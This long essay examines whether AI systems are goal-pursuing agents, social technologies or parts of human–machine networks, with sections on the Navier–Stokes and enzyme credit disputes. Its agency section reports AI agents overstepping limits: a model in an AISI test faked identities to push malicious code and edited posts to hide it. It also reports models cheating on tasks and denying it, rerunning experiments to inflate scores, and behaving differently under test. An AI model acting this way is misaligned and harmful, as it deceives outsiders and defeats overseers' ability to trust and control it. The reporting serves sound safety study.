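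A week of skilled work involves many decisions about what to do next. When software completes that work unaided, no person chose the steps, so the software's goal has to explain how they fit together. This is good support for the claim that AI agents can pursue goals without people involved. But a 50% success rate is well below what most employers would accept, and a person who checks the result will still have plenty to do.

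The figure also depends on the kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests in the update that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on its own everyday work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

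### The July 2026 incident

The clearest recent case of an AI agent doing what nobody around it wanted comes from a safety test. In July 2026 AISI challenged several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, as a test of their cybersecurity skills. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see the most they could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents then acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation.

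In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to accept the code. When somebody questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

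| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. No one had instructed it to deceive anyone. This fits the separate-agent argument well, since one could predict the invented identities, the edited posts and the changes of approach from the goal of finding the data, but not from the wishes of AISI's staff.

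Still, AISI set the goal and created much of the situation. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the challenge appear impossible within its intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty prompt isn't the whole explanation. The incident is evidence that an agent can choose means its operators would reject, but it is much weaker evidence for final goals of the kind Bostrom had in mind.

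The runs were not fully independent of each other either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Some of the nine runs may therefore have benefited from an earlier one.

Similar cases exist outside this test. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 involved both overstepping the task and deception. We can't infer from this list how often such incidents happen, because it leaves out uneventful runs.

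### The same scenarios with different models

An agent's conduct seems to depend on which model is running as well as on the agent's situation. AISI ran cybersecurity tests on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. Language models simulated everything outside the agent, so none of its actions reached the real world. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Among other things, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, as Mythos 5 had done in July.

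Because the three models faced the same kind of simulated test, the difference in rates is hard to explain unless the models themselves differ. All three come from OpenAI, so the company's general approach can't be the whole explanation. AISI had also turned off GPT-6 Astra's filters against misuse to see what the model attempts when nothing blocks it. In the AISI incident too, Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models never did.

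These comparisons show that behavior depends partly on the model, but not that the model is an agent. A car's top speed depends on its engine, but that doesn't make the engine the driver. To show that the model is an agent, we also need to find that a goal predicts what it does across different settings, as one seems to in the most serious AISI run.

The settings also matter. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in another set of AISI tests cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. When every model does the same thing, their shared tasks or training methods are a likely cause. Cheating can also spread from one agent to another.

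In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject this way of looking for agency. They draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to each other in particular settings, not a property that an individual has more or less of. They also suspect that companies want the public to see their models as agents because this may shift the blame for what the models do. That suspicion is reasonable, but Mythos 5 would have overstepped just as often if nobody had called it an agent, and testers need to know how often it oversteps to predict what it will do next. People have to decide which actions count as unsanctioned, so part of the measurement is social even if the difference between models isn't.

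### Can AI agents invent a training method?

The strongest evidence against AI agents being self-sufficient comes from having them do research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to develop a new way of training AI. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently invented in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

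By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting point. But it made training much slower, and after adjusting for this, Owen and Bye estimate that it achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Newer models, which had probably met SDPO in their training data, didn't fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments, so the task evidently involves difficulties beyond having the idea. METR (2026) came to a compatible view of a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

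These results count against the idea that people are dispensable, but much less against the idea that AI systems are agents, since a bad chess player still plays to win. They do make the separate-agent view less urgent, because an agent that can't do original research needs people for longer, and those people have more chances to notice what it is doing.

The models' failures in the Epoch test also fit the claim that an AI agent's goals can differ from those of its users. When they made no progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. The records show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are versions of a network saved during training. Epoch wanted a useful method, but the goal of getting a high score better predicts the reruns.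 Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior, and only deliberate cheating would clearly support the argument.

### Dependence on power, chips and money

No AI agent can run without servers and electricity. People make the chips, generate the power and pay the bills, so a critic can say that an AI agent is no more separate from the organisations behind it than a hand is from a body.

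An AI system's dependence on people isn't enough to make them part of it. A diver who breathes through a hose depends completely on the crew in the boat, but still decides where to swim. The crew keeps the diver alive without doing any of the diver's thinking, as oxygen does for Otto, and this kind of support doesn't make something part of a thinking system. If it did, the power station that supplies the warehouse agent would be part of that agent, and of every business in town.

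The objection has more force as a point about control, since people can always turn off the servers and perhaps AI agents need no other restraint. But an off switch helps only if the people who can use it know there is a reason to, and in the AISI incident they didn't know for three days. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and the first security alert came on July 28. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents as they worked. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

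People can also come to depend on AI agents. A company that has handed its inspections, accounts and customer service to them can still switch them off, but it may lose a week's business. Bostrom adds that a system with almost any goal has some reason to stay running and acquire resources, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. The AISI incident doesn't support this claim, because none of the agents tried to break out of their sealed environment or attack AISI's other systems. It does support AISI's more modest lesson that testers should limit in advance what an agent can reach and not count on it to respect its limits.

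### Goals copied from human writing

Language models learn from human text, which is full of people who scheme, flatter and cut corners. An agent that invents false identities to win an argument may be reproducing a pattern from that text. On this objection, the goals we see belong to the writers, and the model only imitates them.

However, knowing a system's goal can help predict what it will do next, wherever the goal came from. People pick up ambitions from their parents and from novels, and we don't say the ambitions belong to the novelists. The software maintainer would have been no better off knowing that the model applying the pressure had learned to do so from human examples.

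The models' conduct comes from reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, whether or not a person ever wrote anything like it. As Newsroom America notes, it has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Chai and Railton mention AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, without human games to copy. AlphaZero shows that software can pursue a goal without imitating anyone, but because it is not a language model, it doesn't show how much of a chatbot's conduct comes from imitation.

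The objection is harder to answer when it concerns how stable a copied goal is. An actor who plays a burglar stops stealing when the play ends. If a model's apparent goals are roles like this, a small change in the situation might remove them, and they would be a poor basis for predicting the model's behavior outside the test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up from October, provides some evidence on this. The researchers replayed the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so, as we might expect from a model playing the hacker in an exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. So the assumption that it was trying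 to finish the task predicts its conduct better than the assumption that it thought this was a game.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. If it comes from training, it should carry over to ordinary use, but if it comes from awareness, the newer models may behave worse when nothing around them looks like a test.

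A system whose answers and actions don't match in this way is a less orderly agent than the π in Legg and Hutter's formula. Testers can't rely on its statements about its own goals, so they have to watch its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues advise them to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes a statement that the situation is a simulation.

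## The case that AI is a social technology

An AI agent that copied its goals from human writing may still pursue them, so the copying alone doesn't show that only the writers are acting. Supporters of the *social-technology view* think the copying does show what kind of thing a large model is. Farrell and colleagues set out the argument in *Science* in March 2025, calling the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". On their view, asking what a language model wants is a category error, a bit like asking what a library wants.

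### From libraries to language models

The argument starts from how much people depend on each other's knowledge. Farrell and colleagues describe *cultural technologies*, such as writing, print and Internet search, which pass on what people know. They distinguish these from *social technologies*, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, which gather information from many people and coordinate what they do. They think large models combine the two.

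People who consider AI a social technology point to the human contributions it depends on. Developers train a model on text and pictures that people made and posted online. Tens of thousands of workers then rate its answers, and developers use the ratings to train it further. Users contribute as well, because getting a useful answer takes background knowledge and some ingenuity.

*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) explains what the model does with this material. A language model assigns a probability to every sequence of words, and developers fit it by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the parameters that make the training text as probable as possible. Suppose 1,000 job applications contain the words "I am writing", followed by "to" in 700 and "about" in 300. If the model gives "to" a probability of *p* and "about" a probability of 1 − *p*,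 the probability of all 1,000 next words is *p*^700 × (1 − *p*)^300, which is highest when *p* is 0.7. The best-fitting model therefore reproduces the proportions in the applications.

A prompt fixes the beginning of a text, and the model samples from what tends to follow. Most prompts are new, so the model also has to treat different-looking contexts as similar, which statisticians call smoothing. This lets it write an application for a job that nobody has applied for before.

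According to Farrell and colleagues, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is therefore really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the answers. The chatbot connects the user to these people, much as a market connects a shopper to a farmer.

The last premise is about what models lack. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models only sample text and images, with no conception of truth or falsity, and that more data and computing power won't change this. Shalizi adds that they don't even have goals in the way a thermostat does. Telling a model to "be an agent" just makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. (A footnote half-jokingly allows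 one goal. Left to run forever, a model of the current type would forget its prompt and settle into a fixed mix of outputs, and one could say it was aiming for that mix. Nobody who worries about AI has this goal in mind.)

### What a summary leaves out

The comparison with markets and bureaucracies depends on the idea of a *coarse-graining*, a description that keeps a few features of something complicated and discards the rest.

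A price is one example. Suppose the price of timber rises from 100 to 120 because a storm has flattened a forest. A builder who sees only the price will rightly use less timber, and would do the same if the cause were a strike at a sawmill. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets work because buyers and sellers don't need to know why a price changed, but nobody can work out the cause from the price alone.

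Official statistics lose information in the same way. If everyone in one town earns 30,000 a year, while half the people in another earn 10,000 and the other half 50,000, both towns have an average income of 30,000. A minister who sees only the averages will treat the towns alike.

| Coarse-graining | What goes in | What comes out | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Decisions of many buyers and sellers | One number | Why it changed, and harms such as pollution that nobody pays for |
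| Average income | Everyone's earnings | One number | How unequal the earnings are |
| Large model | Text, images and ratings from millions of people | New text and images on request | Unusual cases, and who supplied what |

A model that fits its training data well on average will be more accurate where examples are common than where they are rare. The warehouse agent might recognise an ordinary leak but misjudge damage that few people have described.

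A simplification can also favor some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. If the top grade required a quality score of 80, the owner of a storage elevator could buy a bushel scoring 90 for $1.00 and one scoring 72 for $0.80, mix them to get a score of 81, and sell both as top grade for $2.00. The owner would make 20 cents from the grading system, and the farmer with the poorer grain would get none of it. Farmers suspected that something like this was happening but found it hard to explain what was wrong with a system that looked so technical. People whose complaints or job applications pass through a language model may have the same difficulty, especially because nobody fully understands which details the model discards.

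### A program made of people

Much of this argument comes from Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, political science and computer science. Simon thought people can process only a little information themselves, so they rely on outside arrangements to process much of it for them. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes Simon's description of bureaucracies and business organizations as "vast distributed computers". In 1956 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", and that name describes the work of a tax office as well as that of a computer.

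Newell and Simon ran one of the first AI programs on people. Their Logic Theorist was designed to prove theorems, but in January 1956 the computer they needed to run it had not arrived. Shalizi recounts that they wrote the parts of the program on index cards and gave the cards to Simon's wife, their three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one subroutine, or recited one part of the memory, when a higher-level routine called for it. The group proved the theorems. Simon later compared the participants to the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, whom Socrates leads through a piece of geometry by asking questions, and considered them as little responsible for the result as the boy was for his.

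This is an unusually clear case of people as parts of a program. It meets Smart's condition about control, since the cards determined who did what and when. But it is weaker support for the social-technology view than it may seem, because the same program later ran on a machine with no people in it. The evening shows that people and circuits can fill the same roles, but not that everything that fills those roles is a social institution.

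### AI in government offices

Supporters of the view have applied it in most detail to bureaucracy, where some AI enthusiasts expect agents to replace officials. They reason that officials distort a leader's orders as they pass them down, whereas software will follow them exactly.

On the social-technology view, this misunderstands what officials do. During the Depression, the US Work Projects Administration had to help the unemployed immediately and also stimulate the economy, and the best projects for one goal were not always the best for the other. Officials could tell an AI agent to balance the two goals, but the goals have no common unit, so no score can measure how well it balanced them. Somebody still has to make a political choice. Officials at every level make such choices and adjust to each other as they go.

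Officials also learn from odd cases. An official who meets an applicant the rules don't cover may start to understand the rules differently, while a model may put the applicant in a familiar category with high confidence. People also adapt to whatever their superiors measure. Chinese provincial officials whose careers depended on growth figures learned to manipulate those figures. If their superiors read summaries written by a language model instead, the officials can tailor their documents to the model. It's hard to predict whether this would strengthen the central government or the provinces.

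Models are still useful in an office. They are very good at translating between different departments' jargon, for instance, although departments sometimes use different words because they work differently.

Supporters of this view treat AI agents mostly as tools that officials deploy. They doubt that the language models inside agents are *optimizers*, systems that consistently steer toward one objective, so they expect offices full of agents to be less controllable than either enthusiasts or critics think. This is a reasonable warning to a government, but a weaker reason to deny that the software is an agent. People aren't consistent optimizers either, and at least one model in the UK institute's test pursued its goal persistently enough to invent false identities.

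### Does it follow that a model is not an agent?

The human origin of AI models can't settle the matter, since people also get much of what they know and want from others. Farrell and colleagues answer that people also invent things, and that without innovation "there would be no point to imitation". But this answer makes the argument depend on what models can do rather than where they come from.

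Comparing AI models to institutions doesn't settle whether they are agents either. List thinks companies are agents, and companies are clearly social technologies too. Farrell and colleagues regard talk of markets and states as agents as a convenient fiction, and see chatbots as successors to fictional characters like Peter Rabbit. They may be right about markets. But if List is right about companies, something can both organize relations among people and pursue goals of its own, so showing that a model organizes relations among people leaves open whether it also pursues its own goals.

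The remaining premise, about abilities, is strongest for a model that has only learned to predict text. Shalizi acknowledges in another footnote that training on human ratings aims at a different distribution from that of the original text. Trial-and-error training can take a model's output much further from that text. Suppose a model writes one correct proof for every 99 wrong ones, and training that rewards correct proofs multiplies their odds by 1,000. The odds become 1,000 to 99, so about 91% of the proofs are now correct. Knowing what the training rewarded would then help more in predicting the next proof than knowing what people usually write. Real training is messier, but the same reasoning applies to an AI agent rewarded for finishing tasks.

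Tools also complicate the claim about truth. A model may have no conception of truth, but when it runs in a loop with a program that checks proofs, the program rejects the invalid ones. Whether the system can tell true from false then depends on whether we count the checker as part of it.

Farrell and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI could become an agent. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't acquire the abilities they list, and they mention attempts in robotics, but in March 2025 they judged all such systems to be "very far" from people. Their conclusion concerns large models at that time and in the immediate future. It may not apply to the AI agents of late 2026, so it would be unfair to treat those agents as a refutation of it.

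In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) makes a version of this argument that is meant to hold however capable models become. When a person and a language model exchange words, only the person can judge whether an answer is correct, be held to it, or give it standing by relying on it. This difference comes from their positions within a human practice, so the model could not remove it by passing any test of its behavior. If the warehouse report describes a leaking roof as sound, for example, the company can ask the manager to justify approving it and discipline him if he can't, but it has no comparable way to hold the model to account.

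This is plausible as an account of who is accountable, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss agency in the predictive sense used here. Some of what an AI agent does also takes effect without anyone accepting it. Unlike a report, which matters only if somebody relies on it, a payment leaves the account even if nobody has read the agent's reasons.

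### The Navier–Stokes dispute

If large models mainly give people access to what other people know, it should be hard to separate the credit for a model's results from the credit people deserve. Two disputes in the autumn of 2026 were about this problem.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. There is a $1 million prize for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

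OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how this happened. The company started work on September 1, after hearing rumors that two of the prize problems had been solved. Researchers gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and found a blowup without any outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems and showed them the Euler result. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. "Our role was like a bumble bee", one researcher says in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

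Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same kind of problem with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating privately. In a public statement, Buckmaster says that on August 15, with a lot of help from language models, they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. He credits the underlying ideas to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. When Buckmaster heard that OpenAI's result also used a force, he considered it "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach.

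Buckmaster also says OpenAI first told him that its model had simply received the problem statement, and that he learned of a whole team's work only during the call. He asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, and he got no answer when he asked again about training. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone.

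OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It acknowledges that the pair were first to their result on the Euler equations with a force, and points out that its own Euler result is different. It first wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company later called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the whole project, which had been going for most of a year. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory", as Live Science's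 *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports.

The social-technology view explains part of this well. Farrell and colleagues had written that new cultural technologies set producers of information against its distributors, who profit from getting it cheaply, and they expected large models to sharpen the conflict. A good example is a mathematician who pays for a tool, fills it with drafts and then wonders where they went. The view also draws attention to the rumor, which contained no mathematics but set off the whole effort. In Live Science, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions, a risk that someone studying only the agents' behavior would miss.

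The view explains the proof itself less well. Scientific American reports that the AI used forcing, the approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed. But Buckmaster and Alpöge started from the same approach, and we don't describe them as a technology for accessing other mathematicians' work. Building on human work therefore can't be what makes the AI a catalog rather than an agent.

Shalizi mentions *influence functions*, which estimate how much particular training documents contributed to a model's output and so could help measure the agents' reliance on earlier work. Only someone with access to the model and its training data can use them, and they would miss anything the agents read while working, since OpenAI had given the agents a saved copy of the Internet. A more informative experiment would repeat the effort with the papers on forcing removed from both the training data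 and the saved copy. If the agents still found a proof, that would suggest they had relied on those papers less than Buckmaster suspects. If they failed, we would still want to know how far human mathematicians would have got without the same papers.

### The enzyme dispute

The second dispute began when Anthropic announced that its biology lab had used AI agents to find an unusual DNA pattern in viruses. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) calls the enzyme system involved CRISPR-like. CRISPR is a bacterial defense that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

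Anthropic says its AI made the scientific breakthrough independently. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen doubts this, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, Anthropic's model, and that the company's finding matched the team's work.

A supporter of the social-technology view would expect his complaint, since people's contributions are easily overlooked when a machine seems to act alone. But the DNA sequences differ from the text behind a cover letter, because people collected and stored them but did not write them. If the agents noticed a pattern in viruses without being steered toward it, they learned something about viruses, and it would be odd to call this access to information that other humans had accumulated. This would be true even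 if the Copenhagen team noticed the pattern first, because two scientists can make the same discovery independently. The most important questions are therefore how much people steered the search and whether anything from the team's research reached the agents.

### An algorithm its authors credit to a model

In a third case from the same autumn, the people involved gave credit away. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length, or other weight, that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The paper gives a method researchers had sought for decades, which finds the tree without random choices and in *linear time*, so that a network with twice as many points and links takes about twice as long.

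The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the three credit OpenAI's 6.2 Astra with the main ideas, which they write were "entirely generated by AI". They say that they verified, simplified and clarified the result. Academics have good reason to claim ideas as their own, so this is strong testimony, although the three may not know which earlier work the model drew on.

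The social-technology view correctly describes what the model learned from, but in this case it doesn't explain the new idea. A supporter can still point out that people posed the problem and wrote the literature the model was trained on. Everyone who tried to solve the problem before also relied on other people for the problem and the literature. Even if the user is in a relationship with the authors of the training text, those authors had not solved the problem either.

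### Institutions without the category error

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put institutions at the center without denying that AI systems are agents. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and a proof about spanning trees clearly belongs to the first kind.

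Farrell had complained in 2025 that an earlier paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, which called AI a "normal technology", had few specific arguments about social consequences. *Understanding AI as a social technology* instead takes up Shalizi's suggestion that something like Vinge's singularity already happened with the Industrial Revolution, which transformed people's lives unpredictably and created huge markets and bureaucracies that nobody fully controls. In this view, AI is a further stage of a process that began two centuries ago.

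These positions lead to similar research on schools, courts and offices, but they depend on different facts. If AI agents turn out to set goals and revise their picture of the world much as people do, Farrell and colleagues will have to give up the claim that it is a mistake to talk of agents, at least for those systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could accept the same finding and still say that a company with a highly capable inspection agent will gain little from it until an insurer accepts its reports and there is money to repair the roof.

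## The case that general intelligence will belong to a society of people and machines

The insurer and the repair budget affect how useful an inspection agent is. Supporters of the *distributed view* make a similar claim about intelligence, which they expect to belong to networks of AI systems and people.

### Collective superintelligence and AI services

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects that far outperforms every current thinking system across many very general fields. He observed that firms, research communities and humankind as a whole already solve problems that no member could solve alone, and that groups do best when a problem splits into parts that people can solve and check separately. But the current systems that a collective superintelligence must outperform include humanity as a whole, so humanity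 doesn't qualify just by being cleverer than any one person.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model of *comprehensive AI services* that the engineer Eric Drexler put forward in 2019. Drexler forecast that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each limited to its own task, than from one all-purpose agent. Translation, design and planning services, for example, might together do what people had expected of a single machine.

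### How patchwork AGI would work

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, take AGI to mean an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They argue that it may first appear as a *patchwork* of agents that each fall short of this. The mechanism has four ingredients:

1. **Specialists.** AI agents differ in their tools and in the scaffolds that engineers build around them. A scaffold that improves an agent's work in one field often makes it worse in others.
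2. **Delegation.** An agent passes a task to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. If no agent can do the task, they break it into smaller pieces or work on it together.
3. **Shared protocols.** Standards such as MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A) let agents find each other's skills and hand over work.
4. **Markets.** Agents can buy skills they lack, so prices can help to decide who does what without a central plan.

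Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends, and agent A combines everything into a summary. They say the group can do financial analysis although no single agent in it can.

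This may be true of the four agents as described, but that depends on what each one lacks. If they are copies of one model with different tools, an engineer could give a single copy all the tools and no longer need the other three. The group's extra ability would then come from how somebody divided up the tools. The example is better evidence for the patchwork if agent C can read filings that would confuse agent D even with the same tools.

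The economic part of the argument is that a top model costs too much for most jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs a day, and a top model could do them for $1 each. If a small specialised agent does 950 of them for one cent each and the top model does the rest, the daily bill falls from $1,000 to $59.50. But if passing along and checking each job also takes $1 of somebody's time, the total is $1,059.50 and the company will keep the single model. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect the network of agents to stay sparse while such costs are high. If standard protocols bring these costs close to zero, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it.

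In this example, though, the top model could do all 1,000 jobs itself. Low prices explain why there would be many agents, but together they would be more capable than the best of them only if their skills complemented each other.

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could develop slowly as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if somebody introduces a program that is much better at assigning tasks. The patchwork might not need a central coordinator. They worry most about a network that nobody designed as an AGI, because people might not recognise for some time what it had become.

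### Cities, centaurs and cells

In March 2026, Evans and colleagues traced the idea much further back, describing earlier "intelligence explosions" as the appearance of new social units rather than improvements in individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing and law stored some of it in institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They say the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

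They expect the next explosion to involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents, later trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city". Some participants would be *centaurs*, their word for actors that are part human and part machine. The manager and the warehouse agent, for example, would be a centaur during the inspection. One person might direct many agents, one AI system might serve many people, and a person could belong to several centaurs in a day.

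In September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) restated the view in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, writing that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. In *Agent networks*, the technology adviser Neely (2026) quotes their remark that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", meaning a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. Bratton and colleagues locate the network's intelligence in the rules, procedures and precedents of the scaffold, and say a good harness can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. If they are right, the company could change both the model and the photographer and keep most of what makes its inspections good.

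The word "symbiotic" refers to the biological theory of *symbiogenesis*. Agüera y Arcas draws on Lynn Margulis's account of it, in which different organisms merged into more complex ones (Harvard Gazette, *artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, 2025). According to MindBlog (2026), he compares adding AI to human thinking with the step from free-living simple cells to the complex cells of plants and animals. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* describes a working group that explored symbiogenesis as an alternative to stories in which AI either dominates people or serves them as a tool.

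This goes further than Licklider's symbiosis. The fig tree and its insect remain two organisms, but the bacteria whose descendants now power animal cells can no longer live outside them. People and AI systems have not merged like that, since the photographer can go home and never deal with software again. The comparison is useful mainly because it suggests that, after a merger, neither side could carry on without the other.

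Evans also co-wrote the 2025 paper on AI as a social technology. Both papers treat what a model learns as the accumulated product of human communication, and both compare models with writing and bureaucracy. Evans and colleagues cite the earlier paper when they describe what moves into silicon as social intelligence "in externalized form".

The two papers disagree about agents. The 2025 paper called it misconceived to discuss large models as intelligent agents, while the 2026 paper expects most of the "socially intelligent minds" in the coming society to be non-biological. The 2025 paper left open the question of future systems, so the two are compatible only if the 2026 paper is about those systems. But Evans and colleagues also describe debates inside existing models. Farrell has stayed closer to the 2025 position. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, he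 and Shalizi call it a scandal that the 1990s dream of a singularity still shapes debate. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (2026), Farrell denies that AI is an individual intelligence in the making, but accepts that this "condensate of human culture" can act on the world.

### How much of the work can people do?

The two papers also differ on the place of people in the network. Evans and colleagues say that people belong to it permanently, and that human intelligence was a collective property long before computers. Tomašev and colleagues describe a patchwork of AI agents that "may not be purely artificial", because people could supply abilities that the agents lack.

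They acknowledge that human participation arguably makes the notion trivial, because a group of agents that includes a capable person can easily match a capable person. They answer that this depends on how much the people do and how much agency they have. An arrangement would still count, "in a weaker sense", if the AI agents alone set the objectives and coordinated the work, and gave people only narrow specialist tasks or physical ones.

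| Arrangement | What people do | Who sets the objectives | Patchwork AGI by this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse agent, its copies and the photographer | One physical errand | The manager, from outside | No, unless choosing sub-goals is enough and the agents can do much more than inspect buildings |
| An ordinary company that uses AI | Much of the skilled work | The directors | No |
| A company run by AI agents that hire people for site visits | Narrow or physical tasks | The AI agents | Yes, if its abilities are broad enough |
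| Humanity with the internet | Nearly everything | People | No |

In the warehouse case, the photographer does narrow, physical work that software coordinates, but the manager decided that there should be an inspection. Even if the manager isn't counted as part of the arrangement, the objective still came from him. On a strict reading, the rule therefore excludes nearly every AI agent in use, since people set most of their goals. It would even exclude a future network that could do any job in the world on request.

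That seems wrong for a definition of general *intelligence*, since an employee who takes orders can be as intelligent as the person who gives them. The requirement about objectives measures independence, which matters for safety but is not the same as ability. It is relevant to ability when the objective is difficult to choose. A manager needs little thought to come up with "Find out whether the roof leaks", but deciding which unsolved problem a laboratory should work on for ten years may take more thought than the work itself. A better rule would measure how much of the thinking people do, both in choosing the objective and in the later steps.

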